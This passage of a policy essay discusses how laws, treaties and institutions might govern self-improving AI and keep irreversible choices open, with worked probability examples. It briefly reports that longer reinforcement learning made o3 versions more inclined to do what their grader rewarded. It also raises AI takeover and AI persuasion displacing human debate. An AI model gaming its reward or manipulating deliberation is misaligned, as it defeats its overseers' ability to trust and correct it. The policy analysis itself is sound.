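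Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published his company's curve in reply and offered to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) objects that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which it doesn't count. The Darwin Gödel Machine supports the first objection, because it became much better at coding while its language model, and so its perplexity, stayed the same. The third objection is worrying because longer reinforcement learning made versions of o3 more inclined to do what their grader rewarded. A limit on perplexity alone might therefore slow one kind of progress while encouraging riskier progress through reinforcement learning.

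### Which laws reach inside a company?

A self-improving search would run inside a company long before the public saw the results. In *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, Scribner (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who says the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with people directing the experiments. The 3SUM algorithm also came from a model that Anthropic was using internally. A rule that applies only when a company releases a model would not cover either case.

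Companies' own restrictions can have the same gap. Anthropic limits how well Claude helps with requests about building frontier language models (Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). That may slow outsiders, but Anthropic's own developers rely on Claude for most of their code.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does cover developers' internal use of their models. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects whistleblowers. However, it gives the state no power to stop a training run. It also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan writes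 that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less, including some that advanced the frontier, so some of the most capable models may fall outside the definition.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An audit could catch a company that ignores its own framework, but a system that improves itself every few weeks could change a great deal between annual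 audits.

Three major proposals in Congress would go further, and none is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place. They differ in how early they would act:

- *FRONTIER Act.* The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so much would depend on how the regulator used its power to block models.
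- *MONITOR Act.* Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. By that time, the model might already have spent months helping to build its successor.
- *SAFE AI Act.* This discussion draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

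The SAFE AI Act addresses internal use most directly, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, those measures would have begun in June 2028, three months after OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher.

Amodei's own proposal for legislation would also act early, by requiring companies to assess the risks every time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and by letting the government block either. Lifland supports this but expects disputes over what counts as too dangerous, because the science of risk assessment is immature. The AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research, which is easier to measure. Amodei prefers blocking models that lack adequate safeguards, because this rewards companies for developing better safeguards. That is a good argument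 only if regulators can tell which safeguards are adequate.

Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for careless harm even if they follow every rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points but doubts that liability alone gives companies strong enough incentives. Liability is weakest for the worst outcomes, since no company can pay more in damages than it owns, and after an irreversible takeover there might be no court to sue in.

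The main duties in the state laws apply to companies with large revenues, so they also leave out small groups. Yet a small group can run something like the Darwin Gödel Machine in a few weeks with access to a language model. A university laboratory that did this with a powerful open model would have none of those duties, and its researchers would decide whether to run the search in a sandbox.

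## Which rules could keep irreversible choices open?

A national law can make developers in one country wait before taking an irreversible step, but a developer in another country can still take it, and the result affects everyone. Rules that keep such choices open therefore need some agreement among states. They also need a good reason for waiting, since delay has drawbacks too.

### What waiting is worth

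In the 1970s, economists studying wilderness found a reason to keep irreversible choices open. A country can't recover a valley it has flooded for a dam, but if it waits, it can still build the dam next year. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that leaving the valley alone therefore has extra value if people may later learn what it is worth. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn as the argument's requirements.

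Suppose a government is deciding whether to release a microbe that digests plastic waste but that nobody could recall. By the government's own standard, the release is equally likely to be worth +100 or −80. Waiting a year would lose 5 units of value.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | ½ × 100 − ½ × 80 | 10 |
| Wait and learn the answer | ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 − 5 | 45 |
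| Wait, learn nothing, then release | 10 − 5 | 5 |

Waiting for the answer is worth 35 more than acting now, because the government can then cancel the release in the bad half of cases. The calculation compares only averages, so this advantage doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

Waiting can be better than acting now even if the government probably won't learn the answer within the year. If r is the chance that it does, waiting is worth 5 + 40r, which is more than the 10 from acting now when r is above one in eight. Waiting can also be better when the answer is unreliable. If the government follows a study that has probability a of being right, waiting is worth 90a − 45, which is more than 10 when a is above about 61 per cent.

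The case for waiting depends on how people learn. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whatever people decided about the valley. If people can learn about the microbe only by using it, they lose 5 by waiting a year and learn nothing. A trial in a sealed tank might let them learn about it without releasing it. A rule that permits small, reversible trials and postpones the release is therefore usually better than one that stops all work on the subject.

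### Three attempts to hold back

By the 1950s, seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and Britain overlapped. In 1959 twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed a treaty that froze the dispute. While the treaty is in force, no member may make a new claim, and nothing anyone does on the continent strengthens or weakens an old one. The treaty also bans military bases and nuclear explosions, and voting members may inspect one another's stations at any time. A later agreement banned mining, and from 2048 any voting member can call for a review of that ban.

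The freeze has lasted more than 60 years. The claimants gave up nothing on paper, inspection made cheating hard to hide, and mining in Antarctica would have been too expensive to be worth much anyway. The treaty has no expiry date, but that is less worrying than in most treaties because its main effect is to leave the territorial claims unresolved. However, the need for consensus has let China and Russia repeatedly block new marine reserves in the surrounding ocean, and they could presumably block stronger protections on land too.

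Biologists managed a much shorter pause. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, partly because it feared that a common gut bacterium might carry genes from a cancer-causing virus. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with a rule that riskier experiments need stronger containment. The US National Institutes of Health turned this rule into guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them over several years as the risks began to look smaller than feared.

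Asilomar fits the worked example well. Researchers lost little by pausing, the pause allowed safer experiments, and people learned something from it. It held because few laboratories could do the work and most of them depended on public money. But it stopped only the people who wanted to be careful. The organisers left weapons off the agenda, and in those same years Soviet scientists were secretly starting to use genetic engineering to develop biological weapons.

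The attempt to prevent mirror bacteria is more ambitious because it aims to stop something before anyone can make it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria might evade immune systems and natural predators. Several of the scientists had been working towards mirror cells. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, and that funders not support attempts, unless compelling evidence showed there was no real danger. They did not object to research on mirror-image molecules for medicines.

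This recommendation has a good chance of being followed for now, since the organism was probably at least a decade away and few people would lose money by not building it. But it isn't binding, and it will be harder to follow as the tools improve. Scientists already disagree about which intermediate steps, such as building mirror-image versions of a cell's protein-making machinery, bring the organism too close.

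Frontier AI resembles these cases in one helpful way, since only a few organisations can do the most advanced work. But the companies and governments involved have far more to lose by waiting, because they expect enormous gains. It is also harder to specify what they should wait to do, because an open-ended search may make an irreversible discovery that nobody has thought of, whereas a ban can easily name mirror bacteria.

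### Institutions with an end date

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes that any major new law or institution should lapse unless people reauthorise it after a set time, for example 20 years. The idea goes back at least to Thomas Jefferson, who told James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill thinks expiry dates suit questions that people are not yet wise enough to settle, such as what rights AI systems should have and who should own resources in space. The period could also depend on how much computing had taken place, which is sensible because if AI does ten years of research in one, a 20-year term could cover 200 years' worth of change.

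His main precedent is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which he wrote with Rose Hadshar, describes its voting rules. Under interim agreements from 1964, the United States had 60.1 per cent of the votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5 per cent. Important decisions needed another 12.5 per cent, so the United States had to win over at least some European members. For some of these decisions, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days of deadlock, so Europe could not block them forever.

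The other members accepted this partly because the United States had promised to renegotiate. Talks began in 1969, and definitive agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent, took management away from an American company and made it easier to set up regional systems. Intelsat lasted until 2001, when its members privatised it under pressure from competitors.

A dominant country did give up its majority on schedule, which is encouraging. But Intelsat had only a duty to renegotiate, which is weaker than an expiry date, and the interim arrangements continued during the four years of talks. The United States also had reasons to keep its word. It wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and a global network needed ground stations in other countries. A country with a decisive lead in AI might not need anyone else's goodwill.

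An expiry date guarantees a decision, but the decision may be to make the arrangement permanent, as happened with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty came into force in 1970 with an initial term of 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Many people think that was the right choice, but countries without nuclear weapons gave up a chance to withhold renewal until the nuclear powers disarmed.

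Suppose an institution must win a vote every 20 years to continue, and has a 10 per cent chance of losing each one. It will last 200 years on average, and its chance of lasting 1,000 years is about 0.5 per cent. If the institution is harmful, this is good protection against it becoming permanent. But if it enforces a ban on something that could destroy civilisation, there is a 41 per cent chance that the ban lapses within a century, when the danger may be just as great. The ban could instead continue by default while the enforcers' powers and appointments expire, but somebody would still have to enforce it during any gap between enforcers.

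### Space and shares of power

MacAskill would apply the same caution to space, where the first country to collect resources on a large scale could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one, since the sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. Countries could agree to postpone large-scale use of space, or adopt limits that take effect only when, say, the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. They could also require international consent for travel beyond the solar system. He thinks advocates might add such a clause to a treaty without much resistance, because space-law negotiators don't expect anyone to leave the solar system soon.

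The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming the Moon and other celestial bodies. It is unclear about private companies, and the United States allows them to extract and keep what they find. In the post *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)*, MacAskill suggests building agreement that the treaty forbids "seizers keepers" grabs, which would copy what worked in Antarctica. But any member can leave the treaty with one year's notice, and countries have never had so much to gain from breaking the Antarctic freeze on territorial claims. A country with most of the world's rockets could decide that the gains from breaking the rule in space outweighed the protests.

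Spreading power across several actors would make an irreversible decision harder. MacAskill's suggestions include buying military AI from several suppliers, having several branches of government oversee it, and helping democratic allies build data centres and chip factories. Chipmaking already depends on firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, so those places could bargain with a country leading in AI while it still needed more chips.

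Dividing power protects against a permanent ruler, but it increases the risk of a reckless, irreversible step if each actor can take one alone. If each of ten independent actors has a 2 per cent chance a year of taking such a step, the chance that at least one does is 18 per cent a year, compared with 2 per cent for a single actor with the same judgement. Divided power is therefore safest when several actors have to agree before anybody can take an irreversible step.

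Some agreements to share power are also possible only early on. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* compares them to insurance, which nobody can buy after the house has burned down. Suppose two countries are racing for control of all future resources, and each values a share x at √x, so that extra resources matter less the more it has. A country with a chance p of winning everything would accept any certain share above p², and its rival would accept any share above (1 − p)². The amount left to bargain over is

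1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

At even odds, this is half of everything. It falls to 18 per cent when one side is 90 per cent likely to win, and to about 2 per cent when one side is 99 per cent likely to win. If two countries wait until they know who is ahead, the leader may no longer have much reason to share.

This is a good objection to waiting as a general policy, but an early deal also locks something in. Forethought therefore suggests limiting how much of the future anybody can stake, testing whether the parties understand the terms, and letting parties cancel clearly misconceived deals. A commenter replies that powerful parties have often broken their promises. That may be the harder problem, because the weaker side benefits from the deal only after the stronger side has become able to ignore it.

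### Centuries of reflection

MacAskill proposes the longest delay, a "long reflection" in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what a good future would be before making permanent commitments. He suggests it could be worth spending many centuries on this before settling other star systems or fixing any set of values. Free speech and political experiments would continue, and international rules might stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops one firm from taking over a market.

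For anyone who cares about the very long run, natural disasters are a small part of the downside of a long reflection. If they have a one in 10,000 chance of causing extinction each century, a 1,000-year reflection would carry a total risk of about 0.1 per cent. The reflection would be worth that risk if it improved the expected value of the future by more than 0.1 per cent. People alive during the reflection might disagree, since they would miss out on any benefits of the postponed technologies.

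Enforcing the agreement could be much riskier. If the organisation that enforces the reflection has a 1 per cent chance per decade of seizing permanent control, its chance of doing so is about 63 per cent over 1,000 years and about 5 per cent over 50 years. The best length for the reflection therefore depends much more on the enforcer than on asteroids, and centuries might be far too long unless the enforcer becomes safer over time.

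A long reflection, in which irreversible choices wait for debate, also helps only if the debate improves those choices. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has changed people's values much so far, and so doubts that it would in future. A commenter on MacAskill's post adds that AI systems skilled at persuasion might replace human debate and break whatever process has produced moral progress, even if nobody seizes power. If either is right, society could delay its choices and learn little or nothing from the wait.

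### When the safeguard is the danger

Bostrom's urn of inventions leads him to consider much stronger measures. If a discovery made mass destruction easy, deterrence would fail against the few people who didn't care about being caught, so the authorities would have to stop every attempt in advance, which he calls preventive policing. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI interprets the recordings, and officers intervene when something looks dangerous. Policing within each country would not stop states from attacking one another or wrecking a shared environment, so he thinks the world would also need global governance strong enough to settle such conflicts reliably.

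Bostrom doesn't recommend building all of this now. He accepts that it could make tyranny worse or permanent, and that even an unused system creates the risk that somebody will switch it on. But he argues that such institutions take a long time to create and that there may be little time between a dangerous discovery and its first use, so waiting for proof of the danger might leave too little time to build them.

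Hanson worries that a power able to hold off change for centuries, or to limit the size of nations, would already be close to the dominant power that MacAskill fears. He guesses that competition might make values converge in the long run, but that they would converge much faster under central bodies that regulate competition. He also suspects that many people like such bodies because they want to protect the values they already hold. MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson complains that MacAskill doesn't consider that the regulations MacAskill favours could cause that more thorough lock-in.

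The complaint seems right, but its strength depends on the probabilities. Suppose the world faces a 10 per cent chance per century of a devastating discovery. An enforcer removes nine-tenths of that danger but has a 1 per cent chance per decade of becoming permanent. Over a century, the chance of devastation falls to 1 per cent, but the world takes on a 9.6 per cent chance of permanent control. The total risk is almost the same, but people might recover from devastation, and nobody could undo the control. On those numbers, Hanson has the better case. If the enforcer were one-tenth as likely to become permanent, or the discovery five times as likely, Bostrom would. Nobody knows the real probabilities well enough to say which of these scenarios is closer to the truth.

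Careful design might lower the chance of permanence, and each of the usual devices helps up to a point.

An expiry date works if somebody outside the institution can enforce it. A body that controls every army can ignore the date or decide who votes. If its chance of losing power halves with each renewal, it may well last forever, like the rulers in the earlier example who use each period in power to secure a longer one. An expiry date is most useful while the institution is still weak, and it has to come with a rule that stops the institution from gaining the means to ignore it.

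Exit rights let members threaten to leave even when they can't win a vote, but they also let out the state that the rule was meant to stop. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. A long notice period gives the other members time to respond, but it is less useful in AI, where a year might be enough to gain a decisive lead.

Divided enforcement seems the most promising of the three. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a draft treaty by MacAskill for an "Intelsat for AGI" with nine founding members. Each would hold part of an encrypted copy of the AI system, and nobody could use the system unless two-thirds of the members agreed. The founders' leaders would also have access to kill switches in the data centres. The arrangement would be interim, with a definitive one due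 five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever came first.

Suppose each of the nine founders has an independent 20 per cent chance of falling under a government that would abuse the system. With a single owner, the risk of abuse would be 20 per cent. If six of the nine have to agree, the risk falls to about 0.3 per cent. But requiring six approvals can also block a use that is urgently needed. If each founder had a 20 per cent chance of refusing to approve such a use, four or more would refuse about 9 per cent of the time. Kill switches have a similar drawback. If any one founder could shut everything down, and each had a 5 per cent chance a year of doing so for a bad reason, an unjustified shutdown would happen in 37 per cent of years.

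These figures assume that the founders decide independently, which they might not do if they all took advice from the same AI. The draft also gives the United States 52 per cent of the votes and half of the data centres. The United States could then win ordinary votes alone and veto major ones, and it might be able to copy the system while running it on American computers. MacAskill accepts the American majority, which makes the plan more feasible but less safe, because he doubts that the United States would join without it.

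Limiting what an inspectorate has to watch may help more than any of these devices. Bostrom's cameras would be necessary if anyone could build a devastating weapon at home. As long as the most dangerous AI research needs enormous data centres, an inspectorate could watch those instead of 8 billion people, and would have much less power to abuse. That advantage will shrink as algorithms improve. The draft treaty would require permission for training runs above 10²⁷ operations, ten times the threshold in California's law. If smaller runs became dangerous, the project could lower its threshold, but each reduction would mean watching more people.

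### Rivals who refuse to wait

Waiting is worth less to the government if another country might release the microbe first. Suppose the rival does so with probability s during the year, and both countries then share the result, good or bad. Waiting is worth 45 − 40s, so it is still better than acting now unless the rival is more than 87.5 per cent likely to go ahead. But if the discovery is a weapon, and the country that comes second suffers the full loss of 80 whatever happens, waiting is worth 45 − 130s. Acting first then looks better once the chance of being overtaken reaches about 27 per cent.

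Both countries can make this calculation, and if both act on it, both may lose. MacAskill thinks they can avoid this because they will meet the same choice repeatedly and will probably be able to spy on each other. Suppose each country gains 3 a year if both go slowly. A country that races alone gains 5 for one year, after which both race and gain 1 a year each. If w is the chance that the contest continues for another year, going slowly is worth 3/(1 − w) in total and racing is worth 5 + w/(1 − w), so going slowly is better if w is more than a half.

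Cooperation therefore depends on the victim of cheating being able to retaliate the next year. If a single year of secret racing could bring permanent dominance, the victim may never get that chance, and the promise of future cooperation no longer deters cheating. Agreements to go slowly are easiest to keep early, before anyone is close to a decisive lead, and they need inspections fast enough to find cheating within months.

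A refusal would affect the proposals in different ways:

| Proposal | What a rival could do | What might limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Institution that lapses | Stall the renewal talks and start work the day the rules end | Rules that continue until a new agreement replaces them |
| Delayed claims in space | Settle first and defend what it holds | A trigger that comes well before anyone can settle at scale |
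| Power spread across allies | Centralise its own effort and overtake them | The allies' control of chip supplies |
| Long reflection | Expand for centuries while the others debate | Enforcement against every country able to expand |

The long reflection is the most fragile, because one defector could defeat it. The draft treaty is sturdier, since it rewards countries that stay out but agree not to train frontier models. They would get a share of the profits and a promise that nobody will use AI to violate their sovereignty, while countries that refuse would lose all trade related to AI. Intelsat survived when the Soviet Union refused to join and launched a competing network in 1971, which stayed small. But a rival's superintelligent AI might be able to destroy its competitors, which a rival satellite network couldn't do.

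A country with a long lead can also slow down alone. If it is a year ahead, it can spend up to a year on safety without falling behind. But MacAskill notes that a lead this large could also tempt the country to keep control. He prefers leads held by a coalition of democracies, or by a country that divides power among several companies.

### International action in late 2026

Governments have begun to discuss some such rules but have so far agreed mostly on testing and sharing information. In September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the Finnish president's office published. They asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Convening states comes closest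 to a rule for irreversible choices, because it would force a discussion before the next step. The signers did not say what the thresholds should be or whether anyone would have to stop.

The Paris Call of 9 November is more detailed. Its signers promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a shared public store of non-sensitive results, and faster warnings about serious incidents. Developers also commit to mechanisms that can shut down their models, including during training and internal use, which matters because a self-improving search might never leave the company. They accept independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the text doesn't specify when a developer would have to shut a model down.

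The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies. The later list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) includes Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but not the Japanese company Sakana AI. More importantly, the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), which also reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) notes that in September President Trump had brought leading executives together to sign an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation.

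The United States and China, the two countries best able to race on AI, are at least talking. On 26 September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). On 11 November the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted the American treasury secretary as saying that the dialogue had begun (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). The incident channel could help each side tell an accident from an attack, but it doesn't limit either side's research.

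On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He was speaking in Barbados at the end of a summit whose participants also wanted regional pools of computing power for poorer countries. Those countries have a strong interest in gaining computing power, because a rule that freezes AI development also freezes the current gap between countries, unless those behind get something in return. Guterres suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries also need common ways to verify risks,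 and that AI companies must be accountable (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

A year is little time to negotiate an international agreement. Intelsat's interim agreements took about two years to negotiate, even among friendly countries, and the definitive ones took another four. An interim agreement on inspections and incident reports, with a fixed date for renegotiation, might be possible by the end of 2027 if the United States and China both wanted it. A permanent settlement by then is unlikely, and it would also be premature for the same reasons that favor delaying other irreversible choices.
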